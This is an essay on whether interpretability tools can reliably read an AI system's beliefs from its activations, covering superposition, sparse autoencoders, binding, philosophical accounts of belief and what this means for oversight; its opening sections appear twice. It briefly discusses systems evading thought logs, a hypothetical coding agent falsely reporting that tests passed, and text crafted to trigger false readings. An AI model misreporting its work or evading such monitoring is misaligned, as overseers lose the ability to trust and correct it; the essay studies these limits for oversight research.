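# Can Interpretability Methods Tell What an AI System Believes, and What Follows for Oversight if They Cannot?

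## What it means to say that a network believes something

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what an AI system is doing. Some of it studies only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes between them. One hope is to learn from these numbers what the system takes to be true. A belief reading is a claim, based on the network's internal states, that the system believes a stated proposition, such as that a file is missing or that the user is a doctor. Safety researchers want such readings because an AI system's words may not match its internal processing. Whether a belief reading is correct depends partly on how networks work and partly on what "believes" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

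### From text to activations

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example "The cat sat on the", where the model gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

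The model starts by looking up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence. A series of layers then changes the vectors, each in two steps. First, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them accordingly, so the vector for "sat" can come to carry the information that "cat" is the subject. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". Second, a small network processes each vector separately and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

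The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it exists only while the model processes that piece of text. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms these vectors. Pretraining adjusts the weights over enormous amounts of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Later training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so the same weights produce the activations in every conversation.

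A single number in an activation usually means little by itself, so researchers look for directions. Picture an activation *h* as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction *d* as an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product

*h · d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ

measures how far the point lies along the arrow. If the result is high when the text concerns cats and low when it doesn't, then *d* is a candidate for the feature "cat". Here a feature is any property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the activation encodes. Researchers can also push the other way. They replace *h* with *h* + α*d* for some number α, which turns the feature up or down, and see what happens to the output. That is an intervention.

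David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the best-known example of an interpretable feature. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Other bridges could also activate it, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is slightly too specific. The researchers labeled another feature "sycophancy" because it was active when the model was flattering someone. But Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. So an interpretable feature need not be a concept that the network uses to represent anything.

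### Propositions and attitudes to them

Philosophers use "proposition" to mean something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" does not express a proposition, because it is neither true nor false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "the earth moves" and "la terra si muove" do in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*.

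On one standard view, propositions are structures made up of concepts. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The choice affects what an interpretability researcher should expect to find. Someone who takes the structured view literally will look for representations of the individual concepts and for something that joins them. Someone who prefers possible worlds might accept any state that separates situations where the proposition is true from those where it is false. Such a state could be structured like a map rather than a sentence.

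A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. Belief and desire are the standard examples, and philosophers distinguish them by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world and is wrong if it doesn't, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. Credence is degree of belief, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. To suppose a proposition is to assume it for the sake of argument without believing it, as in "suppose it rains; then the match is off". To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

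Attitudes can be active or stored. A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep, whereas actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia happens at a particular moment. Chalmers roughly maps active judgments to a neural network's activations and stored beliefs to its weights. Reading activations can therefore reveal only what the network is judging as it processes a particular text, and a stored belief may stay inactive during every text the researcher tries.

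The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this standard to language models. A deployed model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its activations do, since the model picks up information from the prompt and adjusts its answers to it. If stored beliefs correspond to weights and active beliefs to activations, a chatbot could therefore have active beliefs but no stored ones.

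### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers calls the search for a system's attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, and argues that concepts are not enough. A researcher who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a network can't tell from those concepts alone whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

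Knowing which proposition a system represents would not tell us its attitude toward that proposition. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this has happened, has it as a goal, or is working through a hypothetical. In Chalmers's parallel example from the ethics of lending, a system may believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it may be aiming to deny them loans. An overseer who knew only the proposition couldn't tell whether the system believed a harm was occurring or was trying to cause it.

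I find this hard to dispute as an account of what an overseer needs.

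## What it means to say that a network believes something

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what an AI system is doing. Some of it studies only inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes in between, partly in the hope of learning what the system takes to be true. A belief reading is a claim, based on the network's internal states, that the system believes a stated proposition, such as that a file is missing or that the user is a doctor. Safety researchers want such readings because an AI system's words may not match its internal processing. Whether a belief reading is correct depends partly on how networks work and partly on what "believes" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

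### From text to activations

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model receives "The cat sat on the" and gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

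The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which changes them in two steps. First, a mechanism called attention works out how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them accordingly, so the vector for "sat" can come to include the information that "cat" is the subject. Then a small network processes each vector separately, and the result goes on to the next layer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

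An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and it exists only while the model processes that text. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors passing through it. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over enormous amounts of text so that the model predicts the next token better. Later training adjusts them to make the model more likely to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and the same weights produce the activations in every conversation.

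A single number in an activation usually means little by itself, so researchers look for directions. Picture an activation *h* as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction *d* as an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product

*h · d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ

measures how far the point lies along the arrow. If the result is high when the text concerns cats and low when it doesn't, then *d* is a candidate for the feature "cat". A feature, here, is any property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the activation encodes. Researchers can also change the activation themselves. They replace *h* with *h* + α*d* for some number α, which turns the feature up or down, and see what happens to the output. That is an intervention.

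The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses the best-known example of a labelled feature in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction, or feature, in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Other bridges could also activate the feature, so its label is slightly too narrow. Another feature in the same study was labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model was being sycophantic. But Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. A feature with a clear label therefore need not be a concept that the network uses to represent anything.

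### Propositions and attitudes to them

Philosophers use "proposition" to mean something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" is not a proposition, because it is neither true nor false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of "the earth moves" and "la terra si muove".

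On one standard view, propositions are structures made of concepts. On another, each proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An interpretability researcher who takes the first view literally will look in the network for parts that correspond to concepts and for something that joins them. One who prefers the second might accept a state that distinguishes situations where the proposition is true from those where it is false. This also allows for map-like representations that don't resemble sentences.

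A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. Belief and desire are the standard examples, and philosophers distinguish them by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world and is wrong if it doesn't, whereas an unmet desire requires the world to change. Credence is degree of belief, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. To suppose a proposition is to assume it for the sake of argument, without having to believe it, as in "suppose it rains; then the match is off". To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

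Attitudes can be active or stored. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is stored, and it persists while they sleep. A judgment that France has won more medals than Australia is active while the person is making it. Chalmers places a network's active judgments in its activations and its stored beliefs in its weights. If he is right, reading activations can reveal only what the network is judging as it processes a particular text, and a stored belief may stay inactive through every text the researcher tries.

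The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. A deployed model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its activations do, since models pick up information from the prompt and adjust their answers to it. Goldstein and Levinstein draw an odd consequence from Helton's standard. If stored beliefs correspond to weights and active beliefs to activations, a chatbot could have active beliefs but no stored ones.

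### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers calls the search for a system's attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, and he argues that concepts are not enough. If a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a network, the network could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

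Knowing which proposition a system represents doesn't establish its attitude toward that proposition. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes one has, because that is its goal, or because it is working through a hypothetical. Chalmers gives a similar example from the ethics of lending, in which a system may believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or may be aiming at that outcome. An overseer who knew only the proposition couldn't tell whether the system had recognized a harm or was trying to cause it.

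This account of what an overseer needs is hard to dispute, but it is not evidence that networks contain anything of the kind. Researchers could also mistake separate features that happen to be active at the same time for a proposition that the network never formed.

The project has a precedent in philosophy called radical interpretation. Donald Davidson named it in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later with an imaginary subject called Karl. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl but nothing about his mind, and has to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus facts about its surroundings where they matter.

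Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody has a full description of a living brain. Researchers come close to having one for an artificial network, because they can inspect every weight and rerun the system on any input they like. But they have no agreed theory for inferring beliefs and desires from those facts, and Chalmers grants that no complete theory exists.

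His concrete goal is a thought log, a running list of an AI system's attitudes that a second system would produce from the computational facts about the first. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. The last three entries all concern moving the queen to f8, and only the attitude labels distinguish the prediction from the plan. An extended version would link entries to record the system's reasons, so that a reader could see the judgment leading to the goal of making the move.

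No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which alone makes the list infinite. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes or only the most significant ones, or letting the user search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

Many current models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, sometimes including goals and probabilities. This text resembles a ready-made thought log, but Chalmers finds that it often misstates why the model gave its answer and is likely to leave out attitudes that matter.

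In January 2025 he wrote that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for the job, and he expected it to take decades. He also acknowledged that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade a thought log. In May 2026, Friedman and Duede reviewed the evidence in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and found no consensus on the more basic question of whether models of this type have beliefs at all.

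### Three accounts of belief

That disagreement is partly about networks and partly about what would make an entry in a thought log correct. Philosophers are divided on the second question.

Representationalists, among them Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe *p* is to have an internal state that represents *p* and plays the right role in the system. Theories differ on what it takes to represent something, but Millière and Buckner find two conditions that most of them share. The state must carry information about the thing, so that it reliably occurs when the thing is there, and the system must use that information in its later processing. It must also be possible for the state to misrepresent. For example, a frog might have a nerve cell that fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or bee", and firing at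 a bee would not be a mistake. The usual solution is to say that the cell represents what evolution selected it to detect, and training can play the same role for a network.

For the representationalist, a network believes *p* only if it has a state that represents *p* and works as a belief does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) turned this into requirements that a researcher could test: the states should mostly be true where one would expect the system to be right, they should cohere with one another, the same method should find them across different subjects, and the system should use them in producing its output. On this account, a belief reading is correct if the network contains such a state with the stated content. High accuracy does not establish this, because the researcher may have found a state that the network never uses, or one that tracks what experts widely believe, which is usually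 true.

Interpretationists, following Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system believes *p* if its behaviour is complex enough to call for explanation by beliefs and desires, and the best such explanation includes the belief that *p*. The explanation needs both because a belief predicts behaviour only when combined with a desire. What the system is made of doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of a solid balsa wood figure that somehow acts and reacts exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. An interpretationist would say that the figure finds them hideous too.

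Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever makes the best sense of everything it does and would do. On this view, a belief read from a network's activations is correct if it matches what that interpretation would attribute to the system. Activations can be evidence of what the system would do, but they can't reveal a belief that wouldn't show up in behaviour under any circumstances, because no such belief exists. A system can still lie, since its other actions, or its actions in other situations, would fit the belief it hides rather than what it says.

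Coding agents are one case in which language models seem to meet this standard. They now break a large task into parts, write code across many files, run tests and revise a plan when it fails, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the specification. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further, arguing that people reliably recognise when a chatbot has answered a question and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions.

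Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. A model may behave quite differently when a question is slightly reworded, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs behind its answers. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and the shifting answers are lies. The second explanation would help defend the view that models have beliefs, but it assumes a gap between what the model says and what it believes, which someone would have to show independently.

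The interpretationist standard also faces two objections. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the standard credits artificial systems with too many mental states. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the older worry that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit the same system equally well.

A third group of proposals leaves open whether AI systems have minds. In the 2025 paper, Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes". A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and that is enough for it to have these attitudes. Chalmers later introduced "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*. This is the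 same as the interpretationist's definition of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on real belief. Schwitzgebel, who thinks that real belief is partly a matter of conscious experience, uses "belief*" for what remains without that experience. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gives that answer to a direct question and often relies on it when it bears on some other question.

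These notions apply even to very simple systems. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) notes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but feels that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model is more than one of degree. This may not matter much for oversight, because ELIZA's quasi-desire predicts little beyond its asking another question, while a good attribution to a coding agent might predict what it does over an afternoon.

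The new vocabulary does not make belief readings any easier to get right either. Whether a claim about quasi-belief or belief* is true depends on behaviour, as with an interpretationist's claim about belief. Chalmers has not fixed the exact conditions for generalized attitudes, but he expects to find them from computational facts, so the truth of a claim about those attitudes depends at least partly on what happens inside the system.

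An invented case shows how the standards can lead to different conclusions. A coding agent reports that all tests passed, but a researcher finds a state in its activations that, judging by other examples, goes with failed tests. A representationalist asks whether that state has any effect, for instance whether changing it changes the agent's next step. An interpretationist asks whether the agent would ever act as if it thought a test had failed, for instance by returning to the broken file or steering the user away from running the tests again. If it never would, the interpretationist won't say it believes a test failed, however clear the signal in the activations. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent doesn't have to settle the philosophical question, but does need to know which of these standards the researcher's reading of the activations has met.

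### From activations to a decision

The claim that a model believes the present conversation is a test depends on several steps. The model's activations have to encode features for tests and for this conversation, in a space where features overlap. Something in the network also has to mark this conversation, and not one under discussion, as the test, which is called binding. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, classifies the pattern, and an intervention tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Other tools describe the state in words. Someone then has to determine exactly what the belief's content is and whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model is playing. They also have to check the result against the model's behaviour and against cases where researchers planted a belief and so know the answer. An overseer then has to decide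 whether to deploy the model, retrain it or investigate further.

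## How overlapping features can look like a belief

An activation in a large language model contains a few thousand numbers, yet the model can process text about far more than a few thousand things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews. Under this hypothesis, a model stores more features than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap makes beliefs harder to read from activations, because a measurement along one direction picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. A researcher can therefore detect a feature that isn't active. Even when every detected feature is active, the researcher can mistake several separate features for a proposition.

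### Why a network would let features overlap

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that kept all its features at right angles could store at most *n* of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why letting features overlap can be better. Suppose a network must store two features, each either on (1) or off (0), in a single number *h*. If *h* is the first feature minus the second, a later layer can treat a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This works unless both features are on, when they cancel and *h* is 0, the same value as when both are off.

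Now suppose each feature is on in one text out of a hundred, independently of the other. A network that stores only the first feature and treats the second as always off makes an error in 1% of texts. If the features share *h*, errors occur only in the one text in 10,000 where both are on. Both values are then wrong, so the expected squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing reduces the error when features are rare, and most are, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

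Training can produce such arrangements. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissued report on Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, takes this as proof that superposition occurs in at least some networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as overlap would predict, but Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees has the same effect on neurons without making the directions overlap. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

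### How much noise the overlap adds

We can roughly estimate how much two features overlap by treating their directions as random vectors of length one in *n* dimensions and taking their dot product. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*n*, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√*n*. With *n* = 4,096, the width of the open model Llama-3-8B, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016.

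An activation *h* is the sum of the active feature directions, each multiplied by its strength *s*. Taking the dot product with the direction of feature *i* gives

*h · dᵢ* = *sᵢ* + Σ *sⱼ* (*dⱼ · dᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the other active features. If feature *i* is inactive, *sᵢ* is zero and only the sum remains. With *k* features active at strength 1, it consists of *k* small overlaps, about half of them negative, and its typical size is √(*k*/*n*). For *k* = 100 this comes to 10/64, or 0.156.

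The natural threshold for calling a feature active is 0.5, halfway between off and on. An inactive feature crosses it only by landing at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in 1,450 cases. In a check of a million features, about 690 inactive ones therefore cross by chance. Nearly all of the 100 active features cross too, so about seven in eight detections are false.

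A threshold of 0.75 leaves about one false detection among the million features and misses only about five of the 100 active ones. But it would miss a feature active at half strength about 19 times in 20. Monitoring a single feature, such as one that represents being tested, avoids the million comparisons, but at the 0.5 threshold it still produces a false detection every 1,450 tokens on average, or every two or three pages of text.

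This noise depends entirely on which other features are active, so running the same text again gives the same error. Averaging over different texts reduces the error only if their other features vary, and texts about safety tests, for instance, are likely to share many features.

The directions in real models aren't random, either. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap, caused by a lack of space, from overlap between related features. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" overlap with each other, and so do "heads" and "tails", but the two groups stay separate. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a fairly small set of features, that language models use such overlap to encode relations between meanings. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together,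 the signal that leaks from one to another can make both easier to reconstruct.

When related features overlap, though, errors in reading a belief concentrate on contents close to the right one. Suppose the directions for "exam" and "safety test" had an overlap of 0.3. Whenever "exam" was active, the reading for "safety test" would start at 0.3 instead of zero. With the same noise as before, it would cross 0.5 about one time in ten, compared with one time in 1,450 for a random inactive feature.

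In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 then add up to 1.56, more than the reading for a feature that is active. Ordinary text would almost never cause this, but someone who wanted to produce a false reading could search for text that did. If each feature is read with a fixed dot product, ruling out such false readings for every combination of *k* active features requires a width that grows nearly with the square of *k*, according to work that Shi and colleagues review. Keeping the typical noise constant requires a width that grows only in proportion to *k*.

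### What sparse autoencoders fix and what they miss

Researchers rarely use plain dot products to search for unknown features. Since 2023 their standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of entries from a large dictionary. It computes the strength of entry *j* as

*zⱼ* = max(0, *eⱼ · h* + *bⱼ*)

and then tries to rebuild *h* by adding up the dictionary directions *dⱼ*, each multiplied by *zⱼ*. In the classic version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

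A negative *bⱼ* reduces noise by acting as a learned threshold. Training can also tilt the reading direction *eⱼ* away from features that often interfere, because *eⱼ* can differ from the dictionary direction *dⱼ*. Finally, the penalty discourages spurious entries, so 690 chance detections on top of 100 real ones would be a poor solution.

An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding most of the features that make them up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The autoencoders also had 3,200 entries, enough for one per direction. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three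 of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all from among the most common. The best design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active each time, found 43%.

This was a harsh test, since by the formula above, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of 0.45. The noise would be about 0.26 for the autoencoders that the same team trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active entries. But better reconstruction might not have helped. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), reconstruction was almost perfect, but none of the 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 known features. They matched fewer than 4% of the features, and their entries activated about ten times as densely as the true features did.

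Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked those scores by holding part of an autoencoder at or near its random starting values while the rest learned. On Gemma-2-2B, these partly random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, on whether a description in words predicts when an entry is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. Training does help on a more demanding editing test, where Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that an autoencoder with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. But researchers can't infer from good scores on the usual tests that the entries are the network's own features.

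An entry can also have the right direction but fail to respond to its feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined entries that closely matched a known feature in a small artificial setting. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of 22 such entries (9%) never became active when their feature was present, compared with 77% in a degraded one.

The training penalty is one reason for such gaps. Suppose the feature "short" is active only when "starts with S" is also active. A dictionary with a separate entry for each feature uses two entries to represent the word "short". If the entry for "short" also includes "starts with S", the dictionary needs only one, which lowers the penalty and gives exactly the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this effect, which they call absorption, in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words beginning with S did not activate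 on "short". An entry labelled "this is a test" could likewise fail to activate on any kind of test common enough to have its own entry, and an overseer who checked only the general entry would be falsely reassured.

### What a complete list would leave out

Suppose all of this worked, and a researcher had a complete and correct list of the features active in a network. The list would include Alice, admiration and Bob for both "Alice admires Bob" and "Bob admires Alice". Overlapping directions don't cause this, since it would also happen in a network wide enough to give each feature its own dimension.

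More specific features would help to a point. If the dictionary had entries for "Alice as admirer" and "Bob as admired", the lists for the two sentences would differ. But the list for "Alice admires Bob and Clara admires David" would contain two admirers and two admired people, with nothing to pair Alice with Bob instead of David. Giving every complete proposition its own entry would solve that, but it would soon require too many entries. A thousand names and a hundred relations already make about 100 million propositions, while the Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 entries.

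So the network must have some form of binding, which marks the features that belong together, and researchers must be able to detect those marks. Researchers have identified candidates in language models, but an ordinary list of active features doesn't include them.

Finding a classifier that detects a combination of features, such as "Alice and admirer", is not enough to show that the network has joined them. Hänni and colleagues (2024), in a result that Shi and colleagues discuss, proved that a suitable layer with random weights already allows a simple readout to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are active, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A random layer has not been trained to represent or use these pairs, so a successful readout may reflect only what the classifier can extract.

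A list of content features also doesn't show which attitude a system takes toward that content. In Chalmers's example, a system represents a war, but the list doesn't show whether the system believes there is a war, has war as a goal, or is only supposing one. There might be separate features for beliefs, goals and suppositions, but when the system represents several propositions at once, someone still has to work out which attitude goes with which proposition.

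### The argument from overlap

The philosopher Anna Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a paper under review, combines these difficulties into an argument against reading specific attitudes from a network's states. One can set it out like this:

1. To read a specific belief from activations, a researcher must establish that the network has joined certain concepts into one proposition, and that its attitude to that proposition is belief.
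2. Features that the network has not joined can be active at the same time, and because directions overlap, inactive features can seem to be active as well.
3. Current methods for decomposing activations give the same result whether or not the network has joined the features.
4. So researchers cannot tell an integrated attitude from a coincidental overlap.
5. If they cannot tell the two apart, their ascriptions of specific attitudes are unreliable.
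6. Therefore their ascriptions of specific attitudes are unreliable.

The problem is worse for attitudes than for single concepts because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose a reading leaves two candidates for each of three concepts: Alice or Anna, admires or envies, Bob or Rob. That makes eight combinations. In each, either person could be the one who admires or envies the other, which makes 16. If the system could believe, want or suppose each of those, there are 48 candidates, and allowing for negation would double the number. Someone who only wants to know which concepts are active has just the original eight combinations to distinguish.

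Whether attitudes can be read from a model's internal states also depends on how the two correspond. In the simplest case the correspondence is one-to-one, with each direction standing for a single attitude. The "refusal direction" of Arditi and colleagues (2024) looks like an example, since changing it can switch a model between complying with requests and refusing them. Superposition suggests a one-to-many correspondence, in which a single state is involved in several attitudes. There is also evidence for a many-to-many correspondence. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal involves a cone of directions, and some concepts need more than one dimension. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a plane.

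These labels can make the problem look worse than it is. If many different states correspond to the same belief, a researcher has to recognise all of them, but each is still good evidence for that belief. One activation can also correspond to many beliefs without causing a problem, if the network holds them all at once, as people do. The problem arises when the same state could equally well correspond to one belief or a different one. Whether this ever happens depends on what information the activation preserves, not on overlap alone.

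### Wrong, or only noisy?

In the idealised example, specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. That is roughly a third of a bit for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers, so the activation has plenty of room for this information. Known mathematical results also show that if the directions are suitably spread out and few features are active, a method that looks for the sparsest explanation of the whole activation can recover every strength exactly, even though the directions overlap. The activation width required grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A dot product does worse because it measures each feature without accounting for the others.

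Experiments with known features are consistent with this. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 artificial features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three. The features overlapped equally in both cases, so the information was still there and BatchTopK failed to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a network trained on chess games. Classifiers trained with the correct answers identified properties of the board almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, while the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on the same measure. I think these are failures of a tool that has to find the features without being given the correct answers.

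Overlap can still destroy information. If three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features. The mathematical guarantees rely on assumptions that exclude such cases, and nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for the features of a large language model.

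The network's later layers receive the same blurred activation that the researcher measures. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the input could exploit overlaps between features and make simple artificial networks misclassify it. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep the feature directions at right angles, all 1,000 attacks failed. So if a feature for being tested seems active because of interference, the network may behave as if it were being tested. The researcher's reading would then describe the network's state correctly, even though no test was taking place. Distinguishing this case from a mistake by the researcher requires evidence about what later layers do with the signal.

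So overlap mostly adds noise that researchers can measure and reduce, at least where they know the features. But errors accumulate over a whole proposition. If a method got each of five things (three concepts, their assignment to roles, and the attitude) right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the complete belief right 77% of the time. That rate is poor, but better methods can raise it.

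The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which is about current methods. The premise holds when methods give only a list of active features. It would fail if researchers found a reliable sign that a network had joined certain features and could check that later processing depended on it.

Premise 5 is also too strong. A method can be reliable even if it can't always tell the two cases apart, as long as one of them is rare. If "Alice", "eating" and "apple" are all active, Alice is probably eating the apple, not the other way around. But for some of the propositions that matter most for safety, both cases are plausible. For example, "the model is deceiving the user" involves the same concepts as "the user is deceiving the model", and either could be true.

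### Brains, and an older dispute about beliefs

Brains use mixed codes too. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, often respond to combinations of conditions, and Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that this mixing makes it easier for a simple readout to classify situations. But Orhan and Ma (2015) calculated that one kind of mixing makes separate stimuli harder to recover than halving the strength of every neuron's response would. Shi and colleagues caution that mixing in brains isn't quite superposition, because the models used for brains give every variable a value on each trial, while superposition relies on most features being off.

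The argument from overlap concerns what an observer can read from internal states. It doesn't show that a system with mixed codes has no beliefs. If it did, people might have none either, since the parallel with the brain is close. We normally learn what people believe from what they do and say, not by recording their neurons. A neuroscientist who tried to read the belief that Alice admires Bob from a brain scan would face much the same difficulty as an interpretability researcher. Friedman and Duede consider attempts to match a language model's internal states with beliefs and desires too fragile, so they want interpretability to start from behaviour.

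An older argument did challenge the existence of beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon started from how people ordinarily explain actions. If Alice had two reasons for going to her office, we can sensibly ask which one she acted on. That seems to require that beliefs be separate states, each with its own content and effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon called this condition propositional modularity.

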